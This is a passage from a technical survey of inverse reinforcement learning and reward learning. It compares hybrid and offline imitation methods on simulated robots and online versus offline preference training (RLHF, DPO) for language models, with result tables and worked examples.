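Pessimism reduced the number of rounds in 14 of 16 cases, though the improvement with AWAC on Hopper is well within the noise. On HalfCheetah, two of the offline algorithms were slower than the learner without pessimism, so the choice of algorithm matters. Wu and colleagues report a correlation of 0.61 between an algorithm's speed in ordinary offline reinforcement learning and its speed inside the loop. Some of this correlation may exist because some robots are harder to control than others.

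On a small maze, HyIRL with CQL reached 97% of the expert's performance, compared with 74% for cloning and 21% for mixed data without pessimism. When the HalfCheetah environment replaced 1% of actions with random ones, the best results were 107% for HyIRL with CQL, 78% for cloning and 100% for mixed data without pessimism. Pessimism was essential in the maze, where exploration is hard, but made little difference to how well HalfCheetah recovered from disturbances.

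The main tests of the three remedies are summarized here:

| Remedy | Tasks | Baselines | Demonstrations | Environment steps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resets: FILTER (Swamy and colleagues, 2023) | 3 walking robots, 2 large mazes | Standard loop, cloning | 25 for walking | 1 million for walking | Better on 4 of 5 tasks |
| Mixed data: HyPE (Ren and colleagues, 2024) | 4 walking robots | Standard loop, cloning, FILTER | 64 | 1 million | Higher returns than the baselines |
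| Mixed data and a model: HyPER (Ren and colleagues, 2024) | 4 walking robots | Standard loop, cloning, FILTER | 64 | 150,000 | Higher returns than the baselines |
| Pessimism: HyIRL (Wu and colleagues, 2024) | 4 walking robots | Mixed data without pessimism | About 64 | 6 to 180 rounds of the loop | Fewer rounds in 14 of 16 cases |

The tests used different simulators, disturbances and measures of success, so the table doesn't rank the methods. HyPE and HyIRL have much in common, but neither paper compares them directly.

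### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Newer methods have since outperformed HyPE. *Coupled Distributional Random Expert Distillation for World Model Online Imitation Learning* (2025) combines imitation with a learned model of the environment. This method did better than HyPE on three simulated robots, including a humanoid with many joints, and needed less interaction. *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (2025) tested HyPE with one demonstration on each of two MuJoCo tasks, and HyPE did clearly better with an added incentive to explore. Staying close to the expert's data may be less useful when there is very little of it.

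Another way to save interaction is to start the loop with a cloned policy. *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains why this has helped so little in earlier experiments. The reward still starts out random, so the first rounds of training can undo much of what cloning achieved. In the paper's bound on the learner's loss, cloning shrinks the term for the initial policy but not the one for the initial reward.

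They solve this by taking the initial reward from the cloned policy as well. For a maximum-entropy expert, the logarithms of the action probabilities match the true reward up to potential shaping. If a driver takes the valley road on 65% of evenings and the bridge on the other 35%, the initial reward is log 0.65 = −0.43 for the valley road and log 0.35 = −1.05 for the bridge. This reward is accurate enough to guide training as long as the dynamics stay the same. Xu and colleagues prove a better bound for their method than for the standard loop without pretraining, and it outperformed existing adversarial methods in experiments.

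*Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) removes the loop altogether, so training needs no interaction with the environment.

### When the learner cannot copy the expert

The guarantees for resets and mixed data assume that the learner's class of policies contains the expert's policy. This assumption often fails in robotics. A robot may lack a person's joints or strength, and a self-driving car may not recognize the hand gestures that a human driver responds to. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) studies what is still possible in such cases.

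If the dynamics are known, the learner can pick the policy whose visits to states and actions look most like the expert's, and the number of demonstrations it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of policies. The obstacle is computation, because the algorithm compares every pair of policies, which means about 500 billion comparisons for a million policies.

The amount of interaction is a more serious problem. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues use a lower bound that Jia and colleagues proved in 2024. For a task with H decisions and any number C up to 2ᴴ, there is a class of C policies that excludes the expert's policy and for which every algorithm needs on the order of C queries in the worst case to find a nearly optimal policy. This holds whether the queries go to a simulator that can start in any state or to an expert who reveals the exact value of any action, and even knowing the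 true reward does not help. With 20 decisions and a million policies, an algorithm would need about a million queries, so no algorithm can be efficient in general.

Their way out is a condition called reward-agnostic policy completeness. It compares two quantities, both averaged over the expert's states:

- how much the learner could improve on its current policy if it could choose any action in each state
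- how much it can improve using only the policies in its class.

The completeness error is the largest difference between the two, over all policies and rewards in their classes. For example, suppose two junctions look the same to the learner, but the correct exit is left at the first and right at the second. A correct exit earns 1, and the expert passes both junctions equally often. If the learner goes left at both, taking the right exit at the second would improve its average by 0.5. But the learner can only switch at both junctions, which gains 1 at the second and loses 1 at the first, so the error for this policy and reward is 0.5. If both exits were equally good under every reward in the class, the error would be zero, even though the learner could not copy the expert.

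With unlimited expert data, Espinosa-Dice and colleagues prove that the loss of their algorithm, GUITAR, is at most

H × (completeness error) + H² × (policy training error) + H × √(log M / n),

where M is the number of candidate rewards and n the number of rounds. More training reduces the last two terms but not the first. The first grows only linearly with the horizon when the completeness error is constant, and the learner can avoid the exponential search. A constant error is not necessarily a small one, however. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so an error of 1 permits a loss of H, which is the largest possible. The condition also ignores whether the learner can recover from mistakes, as Espinosa-Dice and colleagues acknowledge.

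Giving the learner better access to the environment can also avoid the lower bound. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that a learner can be efficient in environments where a few hidden states generate many different observations, if it can both reset to a suitable set of starting states and use a local simulator to return to states it has already visited. A local simulator alone cannot guarantee this efficiency.

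### Choosing better starting states

If the learner cannot follow the expert's route, practicing from states along it may be useless. A humanoid robot that starts near the rim of a basketball hoop can practice dunking, but this doesn't help if the robot can't jump that high. GUITAR can therefore reset to states from other recorded data, ideally states that the best policy in the learner's class would visit. The data must still cover that policy's states well, and it becomes less useful as coverage worsens and the concentrability coefficient rises.

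Espinosa-Dice and colleagues tested this in a small maze where a barrier blocked the expert's route. They used 100,000 recorded steps from the expert and another 100,000 from a policy that solved the blocked maze. GUITAR, which reset the learner to states from the second policy, was the only interactive method to find the other route. FILTER, which reset the learner to states on the expert's route, failed, as did the standard loop. In a second test, a 50-step time limit kept the learner from reaching the later part of the maze, and GUITAR learned faster than FILTER. GUITAR also learned faster than the standard loop on two robots whose joints and body parts differed from the expert's. FILTER could not run on these robots because their bodies could not take up the expert's positions.

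These tests show that the choice of starting states matters, but they make good starting states unusually easy to choose. The recorded data came from a policy that was already optimal for the learner's own body or maze, and the learner was supposed to find such a policy itself. In the blocked maze, Espinosa-Dice and colleagues also made the learned reward depend only on the robot's horizontal position, so that it would not penalize the new route for being different.

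Resets did not always need to cover every state a good policy visits. On the large mazes, resetting to trajectories of fewer than 500 steps worked as well as resetting to the full dataset, while resetting to only the longer ones failed. The short trajectories mostly covered the area around the goal.

### Resets outside a simulator

A robot can usually be reset to any recorded state in a simulator, but often not in a laboratory. For example, Wu and colleagues note that a robot learning a backflip would have to start in midair. Ren and colleagues recommend FILTER where resets are available, because it has strong guarantees and works even if the demonstrations contain no actions. Otherwise, they suggest HyPER if the environment is easy to model and HyPE if not.

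A learner can also approximate resets by following a cloned policy for a random number of steps and then practicing from the state it reaches. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues tried this on three robots, using less than one full episode of expert data plus recordings of the expert with some random actions mixed in. The method worked better the closer the cloned policy came to the expert's performance. It had no visible benefit on the humanoid, where cloning performed poorly.

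## Experiments on recovering rewards from fixed datasets

If a robot can't practice, the learner must work from recorded data alone. Some offline methods run the usual IRL loop inside a model of the environment learned from that data, while others recover the reward without training a policy.

### Three ways to test a learned reward

Researchers usually score an offline method by the return of the policy it produces. This is weak evidence about the reward, because behavior cloning can also produce a good policy without learning a reward. In a stricter test, they discard the policy, train a new one on the learned reward in the live environment, and measure its return under the true reward. A third test also changes the environment's dynamics before the retraining.

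The shaped reward table from the commute, with a potential of 10 on the jammed bridge, passes the second test but fails the third, because it misleads an agent only after the city widens the bridge.

### Planning inside a learned model

Zeng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models*, first train several neural networks to predict the next state from recorded transitions. Each network outputs a best guess and a spread. The largest spread, with a minus sign, serves as a penalty U(s, a) for uncertain predictions. Their method, offline maximum-likelihood IRL, then looks for the reward weights θ that maximize

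L(θ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) ],

where E averages over expert trajectories. The policy π_θ is the one that maximizes reward plus penalty plus entropy inside the learned model.

In each round, the method improves the policy for the current reward over 20 simulated episodes. It then samples one trajectory from this policy and one from the expert, and updates the weights using the difference between them. This is the maximum-entropy update from the first section, except that the learner's trajectory comes from the model.

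The penalty keeps the policy away from places where the model may be wrong, but it can also distort the reward. Suppose the driver takes the valley road on 65% of evenings, and the bridge has a penalty of 0.62. With all weights at zero, the penalized policy already takes the valley road 65% of the time, so the learner infers that the driver minds neither time nor tolls. An agent that uses this reward without the penalty would choose either route with equal probability. More data might not help, because the predicted spread also includes real randomness, such as the traffic on the bridge.

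Zeng and colleagues prove that, for linear rewards, their method comes close to the highest possible likelihood if the recordings cover the states and actions the expert visits. However, two rewards that predict the same actions have the same likelihood, so the theorem does not show which is right.

### Weighting data by reliability

Yue, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *CLARE*, build the caution into the reward itself. Their method also learns a model of the environment, and updates the reward r to minimize

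E_model[r] − E_expert[r] − E_all[β × r] + a term that keeps rewards small.

The three averages are over the learner's simulated steps, the expert's data and all the recorded data. The weight β depends on whether the model's uncertainty about a sample is above a threshold. For an expert sample above the threshold, β is negative and exactly cancels its contribution to the expert average. The method spreads the canceled weight evenly over all samples below the threshold, whoever produced them.

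Yue and colleagues tested CLARE on four simulated robots from D4RL, a public benchmark of recorded data. Each dataset had 10,000 samples, either all from an expert or half from an expert and half from a mediocre or random policy. The table gives the true return of the learned policies, averaged over seven runs.

| Method and data | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLARE, all expert | 4,975 | 2,605 | 4,991 | 3,940 |
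| CLARE, half mediocre | 4,889 | 2,135 | 3,613 | 3,879 |
| CLARE, half random | 1,114 | 1,892 | 2,874 | 1,960 |
| Behavior cloning, all expert | 242 | 1,436 | 1,666 | 1,798 |
| The expert itself | 10,749 | 3,603 | 5,010 | 5,173 |

CLARE had the highest score of six methods in 11 of the 12 tests. Replacing half the expert data with mediocre data made little difference on HalfCheetah and Ant, but random data lowered the score on every robot. Since the total was always 10,000 samples, these tests don't show whether adding other data to a fixed set of demonstrations helps.

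One baseline used COMBO, a cautious offline algorithm, to choose the policy in the usual IRL loop. It scored close to zero on most tasks. HyIRL, described in the previous section, also used cautious offline algorithms inside the loop, but it collected new episodes after each round.

The returns in the table depend on more than the quality of the learned reward, because CLARE also trains its policy to imitate some of the recorded actions. Yue and colleagues therefore ran the second test too, training a new policy in the live simulator on the learned reward. The reward guided the training well, and the results were more stable than with the true reward. The researchers attribute this to the built-in caution. But that caution lowers the reward for states that are rare or missing in the dataset, whether or not the expert dislikes them. If the log contains no trips over the bridge, the reward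 could still discourage an agent from using the bridge after the city widens it.

### Expert data and other data

Zeng and colleagues varied the expert data and the model's training data separately. They used one, five or ten expert trajectories of 1,000 steps each, and trained the model on one of three D4RL datasets. The "medium" dataset contains a million transitions from a partly trained policy. "Medium-replay" contains the data a learner collected during training, and "medium-expert" combines medium data with data from an expert-level policy. The table gives returns for one and ten expert trajectories, averaged over six runs. ValueDICE is an imitation method that trains a policy to match the expert's visitation distribution.

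| Method and data for the model | HalfCheetah, 1 / 10 | Hopper, 1 / 10 | Walker, 1 / 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline maximum likelihood, medium | 7,690 / 7,706 | 1,751 / 2,461 | 4,122 / 4,195 |
| Offline maximum likelihood, medium-replay | 9,313 / 9,383 | 2,395 / 2,890 | 4,101 / 4,093 |
| Offline maximum likelihood, medium-expert | 10,812 / 11,276 | 3,366 / 3,351 | 4,049 / 4,364 |
| CLARE, medium-expert | 293 / 2,021 | 3,071 / 3,167 | 549 / 3,246 |
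| Behavior cloning, no model | 2,799 / 4,936 | 844 / 3,237 | 1,248 / 2,823 |
| ValueDICE, no model | −176 / 3,249 | 2,418 / 3,443 | 1,794 / 3,047 |
| The expert itself | 12,108 / 12,156 | 3,534 / 3,513 | 5,284 / 5,366 |

On HalfCheetah, using ten times as many demonstrations hardly changed the maximum-likelihood method's result, but replacing medium data with medium-expert data raised it by more than 40%. The medium-expert data makes the model more accurate in the states the expert visits, as the theorem requires. Behavior cloning depended much more on the number of demonstrations. With ten demonstrations, ValueDICE beat the maximum-likelihood method on Hopper with all three datasets.

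The methods in the comparison were trained on different data. Behavior cloning and ValueDICE used only the expert trajectories, which Zeng and colleagues say improved the two methods' performance.

CLARE did much worse here on HalfCheetah and Walker than in its own paper, where at least half the samples came from the expert. Zeng and colleagues explain that CLARE is designed to match the combined data, so a large amount of mediocre data can outweigh a few demonstrations. For example, suppose there are 5,000 expert samples and a million others, and the model is uncertain about a fifth of each. CLARE then spreads a fifth of the expert's weight over the 804,000 reliable samples, only 0.5% of which come from the expert.

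Zeng and colleagues also learned a reward using the medium-expert data, used it to label the transitions in the medium-replay data, and trained a new policy offline. This policy did about as well as one trained by running the whole method on the medium-replay data. The reward therefore works with another dataset, but the dynamics were the same and the new policy was trained without interacting with the live environment.

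### Loop-Free IRL in three stages

Both of these methods still alternate between updating a reward and improving a policy. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, from September 2026, instead learns each component once and in order. It assumes that the expert follows a maximum-entropy policy relative to a reference policy μ, which describes behavior without any reward. The expert's action probabilities then satisfy

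log π(a | s) − log μ(a | s) = (Q(s, a) − V(s)) / ε,

where ε sets how random the expert is, and Q and V include the entropy bonus.

The first stage finds differences in value between nearby actions. It trains a diffusion policy, a network that generates actions by gradually removing noise from random ones. The network learns the direction in which to adjust an action to make it more typical of the expert, which is the slope of log π. The method then trains a second network for Q so that its slope matches the slope of log π minus the slope of log μ. It also requires each expert action's Q to exceed that of slightly altered versions by a set margin. Finally, it fits V so that exp((Q − V)/ε) averages 1 over the reference policy's actions.

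Suppose a driver's speed on some road is normally distributed with a mean of 60 km/h and a standard deviation of 10 km/h, ε is 1, and the reference policy chooses speeds uniformly. The slope of log π is −0.1 at 70 km/h, and integrating the slope from 60 to 70 gives a Q that is 0.5 lower at 70 than at 60. If the reference policy had the same distribution of speeds as the driver, the slopes of the two log densities would cancel, and Q would be the same at every speed.

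The second stage, calibration, is necessary because slopes only compare actions in the same state. Adding any number b(s) to both Q and V leaves the slopes unchanged but adds b(s) − γb(s′) to the reward, which is potential shaping with the sign reversed. The method chooses b so that the squared rewards are small on average and the value is zero once the task is over. This convention picks one reward, but whether it is the right one cannot be judged from the demonstrations. Omitting b lowered performance on every task. In theory, shaping does not change which policy is best if the final values are correct, so at least some of this drop probably comes from approximation errors.

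The third stage estimates the reward for each recorded transition by rearranging the Bellman equation, in which Q equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. This gives r = Q(s, a) − γV(s′). The method caps extreme estimates at a fixed limit and trains a reward network to match the resulting values.

### Results for Loop-Free IRL

The experiments compared Loop-Free IRL with five online methods and three offline ones, including CLARE and offline maximum-likelihood IRL. On three mazes and a set of kitchen tasks, the researchers trained a new policy in the live simulator using the reward that Loop-Free IRL had learned. Loop-Free IRL had the best or nearly the best final performance in most cases. With 2,000 demonstrations, the new policy succeeded 98% of the time in the smallest maze, 39% in the medium one and 31% in the largest. Some of these failures may come from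 the policy training rather than the reward.

Halving the margin in the first stage lowered the success rate in the smallest maze from 98% to 57%, and doubling it lowered the rate to 61%. Someone with only a fixed dataset could not tune the margin by testing policies in the environment.

The choice of reference policy also affects the return. On Hopper, switching from a uniform reference policy to a Gaussian one raised the return from 3,414 to 3,868, but on the Swimmer robot it lowered the return from 285 to 208.

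On two harder tasks, pushing a T-shaped block and turning a pen with a robotic hand, the experiments tested only whether the learned rewards could distinguish good trajectories from bad ones and how well they correlated with the true rewards. Across all six tasks, this correlation averaged 0.77 for Loop-Free IRL, 0.69 for the best online method, 0.64 for ValueDICE, 0.54 for CLARE and 0.47 for offline maximum-likelihood IRL.

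Correlation can be misleading, though. The commute has five rewards, two for choosing a road and three for driving on over the clear bridge, the jammed bridge and the valley road. With a potential of 10 on the jammed bridge, the shaped rewards have a correlation of 0.82 with the originals, but they lead an agent to the wrong choice after the bridge is widened. With a potential of −10, the correlation is −0.46, but the shaped rewards still make the valley road the best choice on the present roads.

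The gain in speed is clearer. Including the time to train the diffusion policy, Loop-Free IRL was between 1.7 and 3.2 times as fast as the fastest baseline over the six tasks. It took 0.43 hours in the smallest maze, compared with 1.38 for the baseline, and 1.80 hours in the largest, compared with 3.05. However, it produces only a reward, so anyone who wants a policy has to train one afterward.

It is less clear whether the comparison was fair. All methods had the same number of expert demonstrations, but Loop-Free IRL also used a dataset of trajectories from the reference policy. All three of its stages use this dataset, which includes the outcomes of actions that the expert avoids. The paper does not report the dataset's size or whether the offline baselines also received it. CLARE and offline maximum-likelihood IRL need such data to learn an accurate model, so withholding it would have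 put them at a serious disadvantage. The online methods could collect their own data. Loop-Free IRL needs no interaction during training, but someone has to run the reference policy in the environment beforehand.

### Reward learning as a linear program

A linear program finds the best values of some unknowns when the goal and all the constraints are linear. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations*, use one to find rewards without training a policy. A reward r is feasible if there are state values v such that

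v(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γE[v(s′)] for every state and action,

and the average starting value equals the expert's return. The first condition means that no policy can earn more than v, and the second that the expert earns exactly that much. On the commute (with γ = 1), these conditions require 3θ₁ ≥ 3.5θ₁ + θ₂, which is the condition from the first section.

In the offline version, Kim and colleagues replace the transition probabilities and the expert's visitation distribution with frequencies from the log. They allow for a small error in each condition and set the reward to zero for any state-action pair missing from the log. Their guarantee covers only comparisons with policies whose behavior does not differ too much from the expert's data.

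A reward of zero everywhere still satisfies all the conditions. To avoid it, they choose the feasible reward that gives the expert the largest lead over a poor policy, such as one that acts at random. This requires a few recorded trajectories from that policy. They can also add people's comparisons between pairs of trajectories as further linear constraints.

One experiment tested a linear program for learning rewards on random problems with ten states and two actions, averaging over 200 runs for each sample size. The learned reward was used to plan in the true environment, and the error was the difference between the resulting visitation distribution and the best one under the true reward. The linear program generally had smaller errors than the maximum-likelihood method of Zeng and colleagues, and adding comparisons reduced the errors further. The test was easy in one respect, because the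 first action always earned 1.0 and the second 0.9, which made the same action best in every state.

### Several imperfect demonstrators

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* extended the linear program in May 2026. For each demonstrator, the user sets a limit on how far that person's return may fall below the best possible return. A reward is feasible only if it satisfies all these limits. A limit that is too strict can exclude the true reward, while loose limits leave many feasible rewards. If the limits are unknown, the paper suggests starting with loose ones and tightening them gradually.

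The first experiment used 20 × 20 grids with 20 portals that serve as shortcuts. In one version, the first demonstrator knew one portal, the second knew two, and so on, up to an optimal demonstrator who knew all 20. In the other, each demonstrator knew only one portal, and no two knew the same one. The table shows how far the truly best policy fell short of the highest possible score under the learned reward, averaged over 20 maps.

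| Demonstrators | Linear program, 1 / 20 demonstrators | Maximum entropy, 1 / 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|
| Each knows more portals than the last | 0.428 / 0.002 | 0.594 / 0.330 |
| Each knows one different portal | 0.389 / 0.043 | 0.564 / 0.550 |

In the second version, the linear program combined the demonstrators' knowledge even though none of them was close to optimal. Maximum-entropy IRL fitted their average behavior and barely improved. But a reward that is equal everywhere would get the best possible score on this measure, zero, because it makes every policy optimal. The scores are therefore informative only if the method avoids such rewards, which it again tries to do by maximizing the margin by which the demonstrators outperform a poor policy.

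The second experiment used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, on arithmetic problems that require up to five calls to tools such as "add" or "divide". Each of five artificial demonstrators knew one tool and wrote a placeholder for every other tool. After training, the model had to score a correct answer above one with a single wrong tool name. With the linear-programming method, it did so 64% of the time when trained on one demonstrator and 75% when trained on five. Maximum-entropy IRL averaged 32%, which is worse than guessing.

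Here too, one method had extra information. The linear-programming method also trained on answers in which every tool name was the placeholder, and treated them as examples of poor behavior. The experiment did not train a language model to act on the learned scores, so it is unclear whether those scores would lead to better answers.

### Which tests the studies ran

None of these studies tested a learned reward under changed dynamics.

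| Method | Return of the learned policy | Retraining on the learned reward | Changed dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline maximum-likelihood IRL | Yes | Offline only, with another dataset | No |
| CLARE | Yes | Yes | No |
| Loop-Free IRL | No, produces only a reward | Yes, on mazes and kitchen tasks | No |
| Linear program, one expert | No | Exact planning in the true environment | No |
| Linear program, several demonstrators | No | No | No |

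Kim and colleagues leave transfer to similar environments for future work. Transfer tests matter because retraining in the original environment cannot detect potential shaping, and because several of these methods let the limits of the dataset influence the reward. Villin and colleagues found that rewards learned in a single environment transferred worse than cloned policies did.

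## Experiments on language models with fixed and freshly sampled responses

A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Inverse-RLignment* (2024) points out that each action just adds a token to the text, so the learner knows in advance what every action leads to.

An online learner can still sample new responses and ask people to judge them, while an offline learner can do neither. Sampling requires only computation, but new evidence about what people want comes only from the judgments.

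Knowing the dynamics doesn't make the reward easy to learn. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, study an offline learner that sees one score for each trajectory instead of a reward for each of its H steps. They prove that when each step can earn up to 1, the learner needs on the order of H⁴/ε² trajectories in the worst case, even with deterministic transitions, two actions and good coverage. The difficulty comes from compressing H rewards into one number. Their upper bound for learning from comparisons between pairs of trajectories, instead of scores, depends on H and on coverage in the same way.

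### Learning a reward from written answers

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to predict human-written responses, is behavior cloning with the log loss. *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data* (2024) uses the same responses to learn a reward as well. In the notation of the 2026 tutorial by Zeng and colleagues, the goal is to find the reward r that maximizes

E[ log π_r(y | x) ],

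where x is a prompt and y is a human response to it. The policy π_r maximizes the reward minus β times the KL divergence from a reference model, usually the SFT model. The KL divergence measures how far the new model's response probabilities have moved from the reference model's. This policy has the form

π_r(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β).

Suppose a driver asks for a way home, and the reference model outputs the valley road 20% of the time and the bridge 80%. If people suggest the valley road 65% of the time and β is 1, the best reward is about 2 points higher for the valley road than for the bridge.

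The learner can't list every possible response, so the algorithm alternates between two updates:

1. It samples responses from the current model and changes the reward so that human responses score higher than the model's.
2. It trains the model to earn a high reward without moving too far from the reference model.

In the simplest version, the first reward update favors the valley road in proportion to 65% − 20% = 45 percentage points. This is the maximum-entropy update from the first section, with human text in place of the expert's trips. If the model stayed fixed, the reward gap could grow without limit, so practical versions use a loss that gives less weight to pairs the reward already separates well.

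Zeng and colleagues tested the method on a 7-billion-parameter model already trained with SFT on the UltraChat conversation dataset. They compared it with SPIN (self-play fine-tuning), which also contrasts human text with model text but has no separate reward model. The table gives scores out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations.

| Method | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|
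| SPIN | 6.16 | 3.29 |
| Reward learning from demonstrations | 6.33 | 6.60 |
| Starting model, no further training | 5.37 | 5.37 |

The new method clearly improved on the starting model, but the table doesn't show what further SFT would have achieved with the same computation. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2025) also reports better results than existing methods from demonstrations alone.

It is less clear why contrasting the two kinds of text helps. The tutorial argues that cloning suffers from compounding errors, but the bound of Foster and colleagues shows that cloning with the log loss can avoid them if the learner's class contains the expert's policy. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that with a linear loss, SPIN makes the same update as SFT on average. The model's own samples contribute only noise, because the slope of a policy's log probability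 averages to zero over its own samples. This result doesn't cover methods that train a separate reward model.

Demonstrations can also supplement human comparisons. Zeng and colleagues trained one reward model on comparisons alone and another on both comparisons and demonstrations. Adding demonstrations raised average accuracy from 71.2% to 72.6% on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. Most of the gain came from reasoning questions, where accuracy rose from 69% to 77%.

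### From comparisons to a reward

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) notes that only a limited subset of tasks has answers that can be checked objectively. For the others, developers mostly ask people which of two responses is better. The usual model of these choices, named after Bradley and Terry, is

P(y is preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

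With a reward gap of 2, people would prefer the valley road in 88% of comparisons. Adding the same amount to the reward for every response to a prompt changes neither these probabilities nor the best policy. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, show that differences between ratings can therefore be more useful than absolute ratings. If ratings depend on something about the prompt that the reward model can't represent, taking differences between responses to the same prompt removes the error this causes, but it can make the estimate noisier.

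The model can fail when it pools several people's answers. Suppose three people rank three routes from best to worst. The first person's order is valley road, bridge, ferry; the second's is bridge, ferry, valley road; and the third's is ferry, valley road, bridge. Two out of three people then prefer the valley road to the bridge, the bridge to the ferry, and the ferry to the valley road, a cycle that no reward function can reproduce.

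Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a reward model to comparisons between responses, then trains the language model on its own responses, scored by the reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) fits the policy directly to the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Under the policy formula above, the reward gap between two responses equals β times the difference in their values of log(π/π_ref), and DPO substitutes this expression for the reward gap in the preference model.

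There are three ways to arrange the data:

| Arrangement | Responses | Evidence about preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Offline training | Fixed | Fixed comparisons |
| Online training with a fixed reward model | Fresh | The same fixed comparisons, through the reward model |
| Online training with a retrained reward model | Fresh | New judgments of the fresh responses |

Suppose the comparisons cover only the valley road and the bridge, and the language model begins to suggest the ferry. A fixed reward model scores the ferry without any comparisons that include it, and if the score is too high, training makes the ferry more common. In the third arrangement, people can judge the ferry, which corresponds to an expert query. The two controlled studies below concern the first two arrangements, and neither collected new human judgments during training.

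### Two controlled comparisons

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, compared online and offline learning on summarization, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat. They labeled the original response pairs with a "golden" preference model of 11 billion parameters instead of using human raters. The offline learner trained directly on these labels. The online learner used them to fit a smaller preference model, which then judged freshly sampled responses. The policies and the smaller preference model each had 770 million parameters.

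Online training lasted 4,000 steps with 32 pairs per step, and offline training lasted up to 20,000 steps. The golden model then compared the responses with those of a strong fixed policy on 2,048 prompts. Online training reached a higher peak win rate on all four tasks, with the largest gaps on summarization and helpfulness. It also generally did better at the same KL divergence from the starting model. Only the offline learner's settings were tuned, so poor tuning probably doesn't explain the gap. Both kinds of training eventually made the responses worse by optimizing too far for an imperfect objective.

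Swamy and colleagues ran a more tightly controlled experiment. They trained Pythia language models to summarize Reddit posts both offline and online, using DPO with the same human comparisons, starting model, settings and number of updates. For the online version, they sampled 25 summaries per post, ranked them with a reward model, and used the best and worst as a new pair. With GPT-4o as the judge, the online version's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher, and the gap stayed about the same when they used fewer of the human comparisons.

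This is surprising, because a reward model can't add information to the comparisons it was trained on. Swamy and colleagues prove that, under idealized assumptions, the two methods produce the same policy if the reward model and the policy can represent the same reward functions. The table summarizes their tests and those of Tang and colleagues.

| Possible reason for the online advantage | Test | Result |
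|---|---|---|
| Wider coverage | Offline training on shuffled data from an online run (Tang and colleagues) | Little improvement on most tasks |
| Better responses | Offline training on pairs from the final online policy (Tang and colleagues) | Only slightly better than the starting model |
| Easier optimization with more samples | Online training on nearly three times as much data (Swamy and colleagues) | Almost no improvement |
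| Reward models make better use of varied data | Comparisons of responses from the starting model only (Swamy and colleagues) | Online training still improved the offline policy |
| Judging is easier than writing | Tasks where judging should be about as hard as writing (Swamy and colleagues) | Online advantage of about 1 point or none |

### How much coverage explains

As Swamy and colleagues summarize it, Song and colleagues proved in 2024 that DPO needs better coverage than online methods because it can't otherwise keep the policy close to the reference model. The tutorial gives an example with three possible answers, which can be restated as three routes for the commute. Suppose the reference model suggests the valley road and the bridge equally often and never suggests the ferry, and the only comparison ranks the valley road above the bridge. DPO can achieve its lowest loss by never suggesting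 the bridge, but the loss doesn't determine how to divide the probability between the valley road and the ferry, so the policy could suggest the ferry 90% of the time. RLHF would rule this out because the KL penalty for an answer that the reference model never gives is infinite.

But coverage doesn't fully explain the experiments. Swamy and colleagues note that adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO narrows the gap without closing it. In the test by Tang and colleagues, offline training on shuffled data usually did worse than the online run, even though both used exactly the same pairs. The gap was much smaller on general chat, and it disappeared when training simply imitated the better response in each pair. With larger policies, it shrank on two of the three tasks tested.

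*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) analyzes how coverage changes as the policy improves. It proves that a learner limited to comparisons of responses from the starting policy needs on the order of C/ε² comparisons in the worst case, where C measures coverage. On-policy DPO, which trains on the current policy's responses, can have an exponentially smaller overhead. This advantage must depend on new judgments, because a learner that scores its fresh responses with a reward model trained only on the original comparisons gains no new evidence, and the lower bound still applies.

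### Judging, writing and the loss function

Swamy and colleagues favor a different explanation, that judging a summary is often easier than writing one. The reward model can then learn a fairly simple rule from the comparisons, and online training only has to search among policies that are optimal for such rules, while offline training searches among all policies. In a maze, for example, the reward only has to identify routes that reach the goal without crossing a wall, but a policy has to specify which way to turn in every cell. Ng and Russell made a similar argument for IRL.

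Their experiments support this explanation. A much smaller reward model picked the best of several summaries almost as well as one the size of the policy, which suggests that judging summaries is relatively easy. When summaries had only two words, online training improved the win rate by at most about 1 point. The advantage also disappeared when the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a human summary. To compute this reward, a model would need the human summary, which it could then simply output.

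Other explanations could fit the same results, though. Far fewer two-word summaries are possible, so the fixed comparisons probably cover them better. ROUGE-L is hard to learn without the human summaries, and a poor reward model would be little help to any online method.

The loss function also matters. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, offline policies gave the better response a higher relative score in 60% to 70% of training pairs. Online policies did so in less than half, but wrote better responses. The loss depends only on the gap between the two relative scores in a pair. Offline training lowered the probability of both the better and the worse responses, but could still reduce the loss by lowering the probability of the worse ones more.

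This may explain why data from the best online policy helped so little. Even when both responses in a pair were excellent, the loss trained the model on their differences, not on what they had in common. Offline training worked better when at least one response in each pair came from the starting model, because the pair then included text the model was likely to write.

### Using the model's own responses

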